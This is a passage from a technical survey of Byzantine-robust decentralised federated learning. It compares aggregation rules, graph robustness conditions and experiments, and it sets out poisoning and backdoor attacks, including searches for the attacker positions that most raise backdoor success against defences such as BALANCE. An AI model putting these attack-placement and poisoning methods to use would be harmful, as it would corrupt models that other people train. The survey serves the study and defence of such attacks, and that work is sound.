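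He and colleagues also ran a pure averaging test on four honest nodes, two holding 0 and two holding 200, with a Byzantine neighbour at each of the middle two. The error of ClippedGossip grew almost in proportion to the Byzantine weight divided by the square of the spectral gap, as their theory predicts. The trimmed mean and median did badly even when the Byzantine weight was low. However, the dissensus attack had a strength of only 0.05. Under plain averaging, it would have reduced the attacked nodes' movement towards their neighbours by a twentieth, and the nodes would still have converged to 100. The trimmed mean failed because it discarded the honest values from the other side, as W-MSR does on any graph with r = 1.

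### Two cliques with many links

Gaucher and colleagues chose a graph, "Two Worlds", on which the limits are well above zero. It consists of two cliques of 13 honest nodes, with each node also linked to eight nodes in the other clique. Its µ2 is 16. The eight links across limit r to at most 8, and since r ≥ µ2/2, r is exactly 8. W-MSR and the spectral limit therefore both allow seven Byzantine neighbours per honest node. The guarantees cover three for the clipping rule CS+ and one for the trimmed sum, their extension of nearest-neighbour averaging.

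The experiments varied b from 1 to 11 and compared CS+, the trimmed sum, ClippedGossip with its rule-of-thumb threshold, and IOS. The paper concludes that the theory ranks the rules correctly and that nearest-neighbour averaging fails before the spectral limit.

A simple attack explains the gap between CS+ and the trimmed sum on this graph. Suppose every node in one clique holds 0 and every node in the other holds 10. A node holding 0 then has twelve neighbours at 0 and eight at 10. Its b Byzantine neighbours all send a value just above −10.

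- *The trimmed sum* discards the b largest differences, which are all honest 10s. It adds up the remaining (8 − b) tens and b values of about −10, which gives 80 − 20b. The node stops moving towards the other clique at b = 4 and moves away from it beyond that.
- *CS+* keeps all eight honest 10s and limits each Byzantine difference to about the same length. The sum is 80 − 10b, which reaches zero only at b = 8.

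W-MSR also fails at b = 8 because it discards all eight honest 10s, leaving no honest value to move the node toward 10. CS+ withstands this attack up to the spectral limit, although it is guaranteed only up to b = 3, while the trimmed sum fails at half the limit.

One experiment by Gaucher and colleagues, an averaging task with five-dimensional vectors, starts in nearly this state. They centred the two cliques' vectors 10 apart, added some noise, and ran 100 rounds of gossip with six random seeds.

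The MNIST runs used a single seed and trained a neural network of roughly 30,000 parameters, alternating one gradient step with one round of gossip 300 times. The step size came from the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph, which real nodes wouldn't know.

A second Two Worlds graph has cliques of eight and six cross-links per node, which gives µ2 = 12 and r = 6. The CIFAR-10 experiment trains a larger network, with about a million parameters, on this graph. The results depend heavily on the number of Byzantine neighbours per node, which the paper gives as one in the text and three in the table of settings. On this graph, the attack above stalls the trimmed sum at exactly three Byzantine neighbours per node. With one, the guarantees for both rules hold, so the test would give little information about where they break.

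Gaucher and colleagues also caution that a higher training loss on CIFAR-10 didn't always mean lower test accuracy, particularly under the two attacks that spread honest models apart. The disagreement between models that the theory is about can therefore go undetected if only accuracy is measured.

These graphs are dense. In the larger one, each honest node links to 20 of the other 25 honest nodes, and γ is about 0.64. The results support the spectral condition on dense networks with one mild bottleneck, but they don't cover long rings or large toruses, which fall outside the guarantee.

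### Random graphs with a fixed number of attackers

In further runs, Gaucher and colleagues linked each pair among 20 honest nodes with probability p, and varied p from about 0.25 to 1. According to the description of the runs, every honest node had four Byzantine neighbours throughout, but the settings table lists three.

With four poisoned nodes, no rule can have a guarantee based on µ2 unless µ2 is above 8, which requires well over half of all possible links between honest nodes. The CS+ guarantee needs µ2 above 16, which requires nearly all of those links. The trimmed sum's guarantee would need µ2 above 32, but µ2 is only 20 even when all 20 honest nodes are linked to each other.

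Gaucher and colleagues conclude that connectivity is the main limit on robustness for simple tasks such as MNIST. But their experiments add links only between honest nodes. As p rises from 0.25 to 1, a node's honest neighbours increase from about five to 19 while its Byzantine neighbours stay at four, so the Byzantine share of its neighbours falls from 46% to 17%. In a real network, new links would also lead to Byzantine nodes.

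### Over a hundred nodes and random noise

*Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) tested larger networks, training a convolutional network on MNIST across 128 nodes that each held 250 images. It used a small-world graph and a scale-free graph grown by preferential attachment with ten links per new node. Byzantine nodes replaced all their parameters with random numbers, and honest nodes aggregated with Krum or the geometric median.

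With randomly placed attackers, the two graphs gave almost identical results. Average accuracy under Krum was 95% without attackers, 87% when 30% of the nodes were Byzantine, and 12% when 60% were. The geometric median gave similar figures. The collapse is consistent with the classical limit of one third, but the attacker fractions tested are too far apart to show exactly where it occurs.

The graph conditions predict much less tolerance. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the small-world degree as 4, although they also list several other values for the parameter that sets it. Before any links are rewired, a ring of 128 nodes, each with two neighbours on either side, has r = 2 and µ2 = 0.012. W-MSR would tolerate at most one Byzantine neighbour, and the spectral limit is zero. With 30% Byzantine nodes, about a third of the honest nodes have two or more Byzantine neighbours. Krum isn't well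 defined for those nodes, since it needs F + 3 neighbours, which is at least five.

The mild drop to 87% therefore reflects the attack, which is easy to filter, more than the graph. The average may also hide failures, because it would still be 87% if 9% of the honest nodes guessed at random and the rest stayed at 95%. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a node that trains alone, so it is unclear how much the honest nodes gained by cooperating.

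Tests of BALANCE, the defence in which nodes accept only models close to their own, show how much the choice of attack matters. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) compares it with older rules on a network of 20 nodes, four of them malicious, where each node has ten neighbours. Most of each node's MNIST images showed the same digit. The table gives the test error of the worst honest node for some of the older rules. Random guessing gives an error of 90%.

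| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Random noise | Attack on trimming | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 12% | 11% | 81% | 87% |
| Median | 14% | 14% | 15% | 63% | 66% |
| Krum | 10% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 14% |

The graph and the number of attackers are the same in every column, yet the trimmed mean appears to tolerate four malicious nodes in one column and fails in another. Tolerance measured in an experiment with random noise is therefore an upper estimate, possibly far too high. Krum withstood all these attacks, but its worst node reached 90% error when the attackers corrupted the input features of their own training data. Flipped labels did not affect plain averaging, which fits the earlier theoretical result on label poisoning.

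BALANCE's convergence theorem assumes only that the honest subgraph is connected. Its error bound does not include r, µ2 or the number of attackers, and is consistent with the known limits only because it is very loose. Let G be the largest possible length of an honest gradient and M the largest possible length of a model. With the MNIST settings, the bound on the average squared gradient includes a term of 2,000 × G × M. The average squared gradient can never exceed G², so the theorem is informative only if G is more than 2,000 times M.

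Sinha and colleagues tested FedSharp on a one-way ring with r = 33, where each node receives models from 66 others. W-MSR would be guaranteed to tolerate 16 Byzantine neighbours per node on this ring. Honest nodes had an average of 22 Byzantine neighbours, but FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST and 32.8% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10. The competing method, Basil, selects the best of only ten models and reached 29.4% to 38.1% on MNIST.

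This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. FedSharp also averages 33 models and takes five local steps per turn, while Basil uses one model and one step. Basil deteriorated similarly without any Byzantine nodes, because the simulated radio links added noise. One of the two attacks shifts a single parameter by a large amount, which FedSharp's first step screens for.

### Do extra links help?

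A node with more links can receive updates from more honest nodes, but also from more attackers. If 10% of all nodes are Byzantine and links are random, then on average 10% of a node's neighbours are Byzantine at any density. Density affects how far the share at an unlucky node exceeds that average. The table is for 1,000 nodes, 100 of them Byzantine and placed at random.

| Links per node | Average Byzantine neighbours | At the worst honest node | µ2 of honest subgraph | Below the spectral limit? | CS+ guarantee? |
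|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | About 5 | At most 5 | No | No |
| 20 | 2 | About 7 | At most 13 | No | No |
| 100 | 10 | About 20 | About 70 | Yes | No |
| 999 | 100 | 100 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

In the two sparsest networks, the bound on µ2 is the fewest honest neighbours that any node has. For example, a node with 20 neighbours, 7 of them poisoned, has 20 − 7 = 13. Extra links therefore help mainly by making neighbourhoods more alike. The benefit is large up to about 100 links, which in this example means ten times the traffic of the sparsest network.

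In experiments, adding links usually helps, but the choice of links also matters. On the dumbbell without attackers, adding the second link between the cliques made ClippedGossip converge faster but did little for the trimmed mean and geometric median. On CIFAR-10, El Mrini and colleagues found that robust methods on fixed random graphs did worse than training with the same amount of communication but randomly changing peers, especially when the graph was sparse.

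A denser network may spread the same harm from a backdoor more thinly. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) models a backdoor's strength at each node with a linear rule. In each round, averaging mixes this strength across neighbours, honest training removes a fixed fraction of it, and attackers add a fixed amount. If the columns of the mixing matrix sum to 1, summing the rule over all nodes shows that the total strength at honest nodes doesn't depend on the graph.

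If training removes 10% of the poison each round, the total settles at nine times what the attackers add per round. With one attacker among 100 fully linked nodes, each honest node holds about 1% of that total. On a sparse graph, the attacker's neighbours hold far more than 1% and distant nodes far less.

Pan and Tang found that backdoors in convolutional networks take effect abruptly once they are strong enough, whereas in transformers their success rises smoothly. Where there is such a threshold, a dense network could protect every node if the backdoor's thinly spread strength stays below it, or infect every node if the strength exceeds it. The model leaves out robust filters and treats the decay as linear, so it describes only plain averaging.

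Links to bad nodes can even be useful if the nodes merely have bad data. In *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have each node lower its own learning rate if its gradient at a preliminary model is unusually large. Nodes with corrupted data then mostly relay what others send, so the honest subgraph needn't be connected. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that requirements on honest neighbours are hard to check in sparse networks. But a Byzantine node would not lower its own learning rate, so the method removes the graph conditions only for data poisoning.

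### No experiment isolates r

No published experiment appears to train a model on graphs that differ in r while every node keeps the same number of links. The closest is *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), but its nodes are language-model agents that try to agree on an answer, with no gradient steps. It uses complete graphs, the sparsest maximally robust graphs of Lee and Panagou, preferential-attachment graphs and random graphs, whose robustness the researchers checked before each simulation. The complete graphs and the sparsest ones have the same r but different numbers of links, whereas the missing experiment would vary r and keep the number of links fixed.

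Gabrielli and Tolomei reuse the ring and the random graph from the original BALANCE study, but they vary the attackers' positions instead of r.

The test would be cheap to run. All three of the following honest subgraphs have 20 nodes with ten honest neighbours each, so they need the same traffic:

| Honest subgraph | r | µ2 | W-MSR limit | Spectral limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cliques of ten, each node with one link across | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
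| Ring, each node linked to five on either side | 5 | 4.69 | 4 | 2 |
| Two groups of ten, all links between groups | 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The ring and the two-group graph have the same r, so a difference between them under the same attack would suggest that µ2 is the cause. The two cliques would show whether a low r harms training as well as averaging. These graphs also show that the usual description of a test network, "20 nodes with ten neighbours each", is consistent with a predicted limit anywhere between zero and four.

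A convincing run would need different data on the two sides of each bottleneck and an attack tuned to the rule under test. Gaucher and colleagues tuned their attack to each honest node by searching for the message size that most disturbs that node's update. They warn that a badly tuned attack makes trimming look better than it is, because trimming discards the false messages and training then proceeds as it would without attackers.

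The evidence is also limited because the experiments on fixed graphs classify small images, mostly MNIST digits, and several use a single random seed. When He and colleagues trained a VGG-11 image classifier, their largest model on a dumbbell network, they included no attackers. The papers measure performance differently. Bhattacharya and colleagues average accuracy over honest nodes, the BALANCE study reports the result for the worst honest node, and He and colleagues often evaluate a single model made by averaging all the honest nodes' models, which no node holds.

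## Where the poisoned nodes sit

The experiments so far mostly describe an attack by the number of Byzantine nodes. But the theory uses the number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node and the µ2 of the honest subgraph, and both also depend on which nodes the attacker takes.

LeBlanc and colleagues show that W-MSR can survive two malicious nodes on a 3-robust graph with seven nodes. The honest nodes still agree if the attacker takes nodes 1 and 4, but the attacker can prevent agreement by taking nodes 5 and 6 instead. A guarantee stated as a total number of malicious nodes has to hold whichever nodes are malicious, so on this graph it covers only one.

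The same thing happens in the ring of 100 nodes where each node links to the eight nearest on either side. Suppose the attacker controls 16 nodes. If they are all at least six places apart, no honest node has more than three Byzantine neighbours. A 7-robust graph is enough for W-MSR with F = 3, and this ring is 8-robust, so the honest nodes still agree. If the 16 instead form two blocks of eight on opposite sides of the ring, no link is long enough to cross a block, and the honest subgraph splits into two disconnected pieces.

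### An exposure score

Gabrielli and Tolomei treat the choice of nodes as part of the attack. Their attacker knows the graph, takes over m of the n nodes before training starts, and tries to move the honest models as far as possible from where they would otherwise be after T rounds. Testing every placement by training is infeasible, since even five attackers can be placed among 50 nodes in 2.1 million ways.

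Their substitute needs only the mixing matrix W. Suppose each Byzantine node adds the same false push to its model every round, and plain gossip carries these pushes through the network. The weight with which a push from node k reaches node i after t rounds is the entry (i, k) of W multiplied by itself t times. The score, which they call Byzantine Placement Influence, adds up these weights and divides by the number of honest nodes, h:

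Φ = (1/h) Σₜ Σᵢ Σₖ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

Here t runs from 1 to T, i over the honest nodes and k over the Byzantine ones. The score is the average honest node's total exposure. On a ring of 12 nodes with equal weights, two attackers on opposite sides score 0.27 after two rounds, compared with 0.16 for two adjacent attackers.

The formula has a simpler form that shows what makes a placement harmful. The columns of W sum to 1, so each Byzantine node's push carries a total weight of 1 in every round, and whatever doesn't reach honest nodes lands on Byzantine ones. Therefore

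Φ = (mT − R)/h

where R is the total weight that lands on Byzantine nodes, including the senders themselves. An attacker can lower R by keeping the Byzantine nodes apart. Taking nodes with many links also helps, because such nodes keep less of their own value. In a star of four nodes, the hub keeps a quarter of its own value each round and an outer node keeps three quarters.

On a connected graph, gossip eventually spreads every push evenly, wherever it started. After that, each round adds m/n to the score regardless of where the poisoned nodes sit. Under plain averaging, their position therefore mainly affects how soon the harm occurs, which matters most on graphs that mix slowly and in short training runs.

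Gabrielli and Tolomei search for the highest-scoring set of attackers in two ways. The greedy search adds one node at a time, always the one that raises the score most. The swap search starts from the greedy result and repeatedly makes the best exchange of a chosen node for an unchosen one until no exchange raises the score. Neither is certain to find the best set. With five attackers among 50 nodes, they could easily have checked every set, because the powers of W need to be added up only once and each set then takes about 25 additions. With ten attackers among 1,000 nodes, there are about 10²³ sets, so a search like theirs is necessary.

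### Five attackers among fifty nodes

In the main tests, the nodes train a small neural network on MNIST for 30 rounds with plain averaging. They have similar data and, on average, four to five links each. In one attack, the Byzantine nodes all push their parameters in the same random direction. In the other, they plant a backdoor by adding a white square to a fifth of their training images and labelling those images as zeros.

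The first number in each cell is the fall in the honest nodes' accuracy under the first attack, in percentage points. The second is the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor works. "Spread out" is a method by Piaseczny and colleagues, described below.

| Graph | Random | Most links | Spread out | Swap search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten cliques | 18.2 / 38.6 | 18.4 / 37.0 | 20.9 / 42.7 | 21.2 / 44.0 |
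| Dragonfly (a supercomputer layout) | 19.8 / 41.4 | 19.9 / 39.1 | 20.7 / 46.0 | 20.8 / 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 / 19.7 | 19.6 / 49.6 | 17.1 / 34.3 | 20.5 / 59.5 |
| Five communities | 16.1 / 27.2 | 20.6 / 56.0 | 16.5 / 29.7 | 21.3 / 64.7 |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 / 17.0 | 19.3 / 50.4 | 17.1 / 31.9 | 20.8 / 60.6 |
| Random geometric | 15.2 / 32.3 | 15.3 / 29.3 | 18.4 / 35.6 | 20.6 / 48.9 |

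On graphs with hubs, poisoning the nodes with the most links does far more harm than poisoning nodes at random. On the two graphs built from equal cliques, it does no better than random placement, but spreading the poisoned nodes out works well. The swap search does well on all six graphs, as the formula for R would suggest, since it accounts for both effects. On the core-periphery graph, the search makes the backdoor about three and a half times as successful as random placement does.

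The gains on the clique graphs are small, and with five random seeds the confidence intervals are wide. For example, the 95% interval for the spread-out backdoor on the community graph is 29.7 ± 22.8. The random column averages only five placements, so it doesn't show how bad an unlucky placement can be.

The placement of poisoned nodes affects the backdoor much more than it affects accuracy. One possible reason is that honest training gradually erases a backdoor, and the exposure score does not include this effect. In Pan and Tang's linear model, if training erases 10% of the backdoor per round, the upper bound on the backdoor's long-run strength is about 60% lower ten links from the attacker than next to it. The attackers' positions therefore affect how the backdoor is distributed across nodes. If it works only above some minimum strength, well-placed attackers can infect many more nodes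 with the same total backdoor strength.

### Spreading out or taking hubs

*The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for spreading attackers across the network. The method gives each node a surrounding region of n/m nodes and picks attackers one at a time so that their regions overlap as little as possible. The paper compares this method with random placement and with placement by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly.

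*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025), which extends the group's earlier study, tested 25 nodes training on small images of clothing. Five of the nodes were poisoned, and each altered its training images to raise the loss. On geometric graphs, where nodes link to others nearby, the honest nodes' final accuracy was 20.6% when the attackers were spread out, 21.4% when they were placed at random and 34.3% when they were central. The most central nodes in such a graph tend to be close together, so they attack much the same neighbours.

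Spread-out and random attackers ended up doing almost the same damage, but the spread-out ones did it sooner. They did most of their damage by about round 60, and the other placements had not done that much by round 100. In the 2023 experiments, with five attackers among 100 nodes, spreading them out caused up to 66.5% more accuracy loss over the whole run than the next most damaging placement. On ordinary random graphs, where most nodes have similar positions, the placement methods differed little, and the differences vanished as the graphs became denser.

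Piaseczny and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why central attackers do worse, but the proof assumes that every node has the same number of links. In a connected graph of that kind, every node has the same eigenvector centrality, so the proof can't explain a difference between central nodes and others.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) tested attackers placed at influential nodes. Three of the 60 nodes planted a backdoor and magnified their updates tenfold. These nodes were chosen either at random or by measures of influence such as the number of links and PageRank, the score Google developed to rank web pages. When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy on clean images, the backdoor was about twice as successful with influential attackers as with random ones. By 97% accuracy, it was highly successful wherever the attackers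 were. This fits the view that, under plain averaging, an attacker's position affects how quickly the attack succeeds more than its final result.

Syros and colleagues found that scale-free graphs were the most vulnerable and attributed this to their hubs. But their scale-free graph had 576 links and their random graph only 166, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hubs from that of density.

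An attacker may not need a complete map of the network to use such methods. When Syros and colleagues let the attacker see only a fifth of the nodes, the backdoor's eventual success rate fell from 99% to 98% when all nodes held similar data. Piaseczny and colleagues removed some nodes and links after the attackers had chosen their positions. In the geometric graphs, the final accuracy under a variant of the spread-out attack was 21.9% when few were removed and 27.6% when many were, so the attack still worked with an outdated map, though less well.

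### Moving the attackers under BALANCE

All the placement tests above use plain averaging, which a single stubborn node can defeat. Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, which its original evaluation found robust with attackers in fixed positions. They rebuilt two of that study's graphs with 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine, then moved the attackers to the positions the swap search chose.

| Graph | Backdoor success, original positions | Backdoor success, swap search |
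|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

The graph, the defence and the number of attackers are the same within each row, so the difference comes from the attackers' positions. Position also mattered under the other attack, in which the attackers push parameters in a fixed direction. With the attackers in the new positions, the accuracy gap widened over 300 rounds, even though Gabrielli and Tolomei cut the push for this test from 64 times the length of the attacker's first model to 2.5 times.

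However, the re-test ran BALANCE with a very loose filter. A node accepts a neighbour's model if the distance between the two models is below a fraction of the length of the node's own model. In the re-test, this fraction falls from 1.5 to 0.91 during training. In the original study, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, the default falls from 0.3 to 0.11, and the paper warns that a large starting value lets malicious models in. For the first 80% of training, a node with the re-test's settings would accept a model whose parameters are all zero.

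In *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025), an attack designed to stay just inside BALANCE's limit produced a test error of 90% with a starting fraction of 2, 57% with 1 and 34% with 0.5. The paper attributes the weakness to the filter itself, because tightening it doesn't remove the problem. Even so, the re-test can't show how much moving the attackers would have raised backdoor success under the original settings.

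The loose filter may also explain why BALANCE sometimes made the backdoor more successful than plain averaging did, which surprised Gabrielli and Tolomei. Their version of BALANCE gives accepted neighbours 75% of the weight, while plain averaging on a ring gives neighbours only 67%. A filter that rejects almost nothing would therefore give the attackers' models more weight than plain averaging does.

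### Different rules have different worst positions

The exposure score assumes that every node averages everything it receives. Its success against BALANCE shows that it can find harmful positions under a non-linear rule, at least when the filter is loose, but not that these are the worst positions for such a rule.

The placements with the highest first-round exposure can be nearly the safest for W-MSR. On the ring of 100 nodes with 16 attackers, the exposure is 0.16 if the attackers are spaced out and 0.10 if they form two blocks, so a search that maximises exposure would reject the blocks. But W-MSR with F = 3 tolerates the spaced-out attackers, whereas the blocks cut the honest nodes into two groups. Attackers gain against a filter by crowding around a few honest nodes or cutting the links between groups of them, and first-round exposure measures neither.

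None of these placement studies searches for the worst positions against W-MSR or CS+. Gabrielli and Tolomei leave placement against specific defences to future work, and suggest limiting the number of Byzantine nodes around each honest node. That limit is the F-local bound, so a search that respects it would test the consensus theorems much more directly.

### What it costs to cover every position

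An F-local bound is an assumption about where the Byzantine nodes sit. If the attacker can choose any nodes, the bound is certain to hold only when the whole network contains at most F Byzantine nodes. In the earlier example of 1,000 nodes with 20 links each, W-MSR can tolerate at most nine freely placed Byzantine nodes, because it needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours per node. If 100 Byzantine nodes are placed at random, the honest node with the most Byzantine neighbours has only about seven, so F = 7 is large enough, provided the graph is robust enough for that value. An attacker who chose which 100 nodes to control could take every neighbour of five honest nodes.

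Worst-case conditions therefore look far too strict when compared with experiments that place attackers at random. For instance, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained networks with 30% of nodes Byzantine, but the attackers were in random positions and used an attack that is easy to filter.

Protecting a ring against every possible placement of attackers takes more communication than protecting it against random placement. In the ring used by Sinha and colleagues, 33 of the 100 nodes are Byzantine. If these sit at random and each node keeps the models of the ten nodes before it, the chance that at least one honest node has only Byzantine predecessors is about 1 in 2,500. But an attacker who can choose positions needs only ten nodes in a row to give the next node nothing but false models. To be sure of one honest model, a node needs 34 predecessors, and FedSharp uses 66. Sinha and colleagues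 placed the attackers at random in their experiments, so they didn't test the guarantee that this extra traffic provides.

Random positions are a reasonable assumption for hardware faults, but much less so in an open network, where, as Syros and colleagues point out, an attacker can create many false identities and join with all of them. If the operator draws the links at random after all nodes have joined, the attacker loses most of its choice over where its nodes sit, unless it can see the graph and then take over more machines.

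Defenders can use the same information. Piaseczny and colleagues suggest concentrating monitoring on the positions where attackers would do the most harm, or placing bait nodes there. Pan and Tang equip only some nodes to audit their neighbours' models and put these auditors at hubs and bottlenecks.

Gabrielli and Tolomei list how seven earlier papers placed their attackers. Some placed them at random or by hand, one used the last nodes in the numbering, and one used a complete graph, where position doesn't matter. On the BALANCE ring, the backdoor success rate with 20% Byzantine nodes can be 16% or 82% depending on where those nodes sit, so a published tolerance means little without the attackers' positions.

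Gaucher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by directly fixing b, the number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node. But an operator can't work out from b alone how many machines an attacker would have to take over to reach it on a real network.

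## Graphs that change during training

On a fixed graph, an attacker's good position and a bottleneck between two groups of honest nodes both last for the whole run. Changing the links from round to round can remove both problems, but each new set of links also gives the attackers another chance to surround an honest node.

### Agreement when only some rounds are robust

LeBlanc and colleagues extend their W-MSR theorems to networks whose links change. The honest nodes still agree if the graph is robust enough at least once every c rounds, for some fixed number c. In the other rounds, the graph can be anything, even one with no links, because trimming keeps honest values inside their range on any graph.

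Against F-total malicious nodes, "robust enough" means (F+1, F+1)-robust, as on a fixed graph. Against F-local malicious nodes and against Byzantine nodes, it means that the whole graph is (2F+1)-robust. These conditions are sufficient, but LeBlanc and colleagues don't show that they are necessary. An F-local bound must also hold in every round, including rounds when the graph isn't robust.

The wait between robust rounds matters because progress can partly reverse. As in the proof for fixed graphs, each robust round moves at least one extreme honest node inwards. Its neighbours may then pull it back until the next robust round, but never all the way, because it gives weight α to its own value. With h honest nodes, the margin that the proof guarantees falls from about αʰ to about αᶜʰ. For 13 honest nodes, α = 1/4 and c = 10, it falls from about 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁷⁸.

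Convergence is far faster in simulation. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated their 14-node network with one malicious node, randomly deleting about half of the one-way links in nine of every ten rounds. Only the graph in the tenth round was guaranteed to be (2, 2)-robust. W-MSR still brought the honest nodes to agreement, though more slowly than on the fixed graph. The graphs in the other nine rounds probably helped too, since about half of their links remained.

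Ideally, a condition would count links across several rounds, since a network can be sparse in every round and still connect everyone over time. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) describes such a notion, joint robustness, and reports that joint (2F+1)-robustness is necessary and sufficient against F-total malicious nodes. The necessity can't extend to plain W-MSR on a fixed graph, because the fully linked triangle tolerates one malicious node but is only 2-robust, and the condition would require 3-robustness. The survey calls a uniform notion for changing graphs an open question.

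W-MSR can fail to reach agreement even if the links from all rounds together connect every pair of nodes. Suppose each node contacts one random peer per round and F = 1. All pairs eventually meet, but a node that receives a single value different from its own always discards it, so no node ever changes its value. Nodes would have to remember values from earlier rounds or contact more peers at once.

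*Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for solving a related problem, in which honest nodes must adopt a value set by designated leaders despite F-local Byzantine nodes. The honest nodes relay messages over several hops. Decentralised training has no leaders, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

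### Pulling models from random peers

If any node can contact any other, the nodes can choose and change the graph themselves. In Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), the momentum-based method by El Mrini and colleagues, each honest node picks s peers at random in every round, requests their models, and combines them with its own using a robust rule.

Requesting models protects honest nodes because the receiver chooses whose models it gets. In an earlier form of epidemic learning, nodes *push* their models, so the sender chooses who receives them. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes, 2,000 of them Byzantine, and each honest node contacts s = 76 others per round. If nodes push, an honest node receives about 61 honest models per round, but all 2,000 Byzantine nodes can also send it models. If nodes pull, it receives 76 models, of which about 15 on average come from Byzantine nodes, and the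 attackers can't add more.

The number of false models in a node's sample varies by chance, but a robust rule requires an upper limit. Let b̂ be a limit that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, holds for every honest node in every round. El Mrini and colleagues call b̂/(s + 1) the *effective adversarial fraction*, where the 1 counts the node's own model. In consensus theory terms, b̂ is an F-local bound that holds in every round with the chosen probability.

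This bound replaces r-robustness. With random peers, every group keeps drawing models from every other group, so no bottleneck lasts. The attackers' positions don't matter, and El Mrini and colleagues point out that RPEL tolerates attackers who change identities between rounds.

### How many peers a node needs

El Mrini and colleagues prove that a sample size proportional to the logarithm of the network's size is enough to keep attackers in the minority. If β is the Byzantine share of the network, h the number of honest nodes, T the number of rounds and p the required probability, their lemma asks for

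s ≥ ⌈max(1/(½ − β)², 3/β) · ln(4Th/(1 − p))⌉ + 2

With 20% Byzantine nodes, 1,000 rounds and 99% confidence, this comes to 331 peers in a network of 10,000. In a network of 100 it comes to 262, which is more than the total number of nodes.

An exact calculation gives much smaller numbers. When a node draws s peers without replacement, the number of attackers among them follows the hypergeometric distribution. In the network of 100, a node that samples 32 of the other 99 has a chance of about 6.6 in 100 million of drawing 17 or more of the 20 attackers. The 80 honest nodes make 80,000 draws over 1,000 rounds, so the chance that this ever happens is at most about 0.5%. Otherwise, every honest node always has at least 17 honest models out of 33, counting its own. With 30 peers, the bound is about 2.5%, which is too high.

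| Nodes | Byzantine | Rounds | Peers by the lemma | Peers by exact calculation | b̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 262 | 32 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 331 | 76 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 683 | 34 | 17 |

For the last network, El Mrini and colleagues conclude from simulations that 30 peers are enough. With 30 peers, the exact calculation gives about a 6% chance that some honest node loses its honest majority at least once, and 34 peers bring this below 1%. By contrast, on a fixed graph where the attacker chooses its positions, an honest node would need about 20,000 neighbours to be sure of an honest majority.

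The guarantee covers only a run of limited length, because if training continued forever, some honest node would eventually draw a Byzantine majority. The rule must also be set for the worst round. In the 100-node network, a sample contains 6.5 attackers on average, but the rule has to tolerate 16, so it usually suppresses many honest models too.

### An honest majority does not guarantee convergence

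The convergence theorem for RPEL requires more than an honest majority in each sample. It requires κ + 1/ĥ < 1/6, where κ is the largest possible ratio between the robust rule's squared error and the variance of the honest models it receives, and ĥ = s + 1 − b̂ is the smallest number of honest models in a sample.

No rule can make κ as small as this when the sample contains many attackers. Suppose b̂ of the s + 1 models equal 1 and the rest equal 0. If the 1s are false, all honest models agree, so the rule must return 0. If the 1s are honest and some of the 0s are false, the rule sees the same models and still returns 0, but the honest mean is b̂/(s + 1 − b̂). Comparing this error with the honest variance gives

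κ ≥ b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂)

This is below 1/6 only if b̂ is less than an eighth of s + 1. Since b̂/(s + 1) is larger than the Byzantine share of the network, the theorem can't cover any network where at least an eighth of the nodes are Byzantine, even if every node contacts all the others. In the 100-node example, κ is at least 16. The lemma therefore shows how to keep attackers in the minority at a 20% share, but it doesn't lead to a convergence guarantee.

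RPEL performs much better in experiments than this theory guarantees. On MNIST with 100 nodes, 10 attackers and 15 peers per round, the effective adversarial fraction was 44%, and accuracy stayed very high under three attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 20 nodes and three attackers, sampling six peers gave close to 75% accuracy, as good as contacting all 19 other nodes. In about 30% of those rounds, at least one honest node would have drawn all three attackers among its six peers.

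### Against fixed graphs of equal cost

El Mrini and colleagues found that random peers did better than fixed graphs on CIFAR-10, and the same held on MNIST. The rules on the fixed graphs were CS+, the trimmed sum and ClippedGossip with a computable threshold, and the attacks were "A Little Is Enough" and dissensus. RPEL's lead was again largest on sparse graphs and clearest for the worst honest node. That fits the theory, because an honest node with many poisoned neighbours on a fixed graph keeps them throughout training, whereas RPEL draws new peers every round.

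They drew the links among all nodes, honest and attacking, at the same time, so the honest subgraph was not guaranteed to be well connected. This is closer to reality than the earlier tests of ClippedGossip and CS+, which built a well-connected honest subgraph first and then attached the attackers.

The settings may have put the fixed graphs at a disadvantage, however. The rules on those graphs need an estimate of b, and El Mrini and colleagues used b̂, the worst case over all rounds of random sampling. With 100 nodes, 10 attackers and 15 links per node, b̂ is 7 for a 200-round run, whereas the worst-placed honest node on one fixed random graph typically has about five Byzantine neighbours. CS+ clips 2b neighbours, so with b = 7 it would clip 14 out of about 15, and honest models would mix very slowly.

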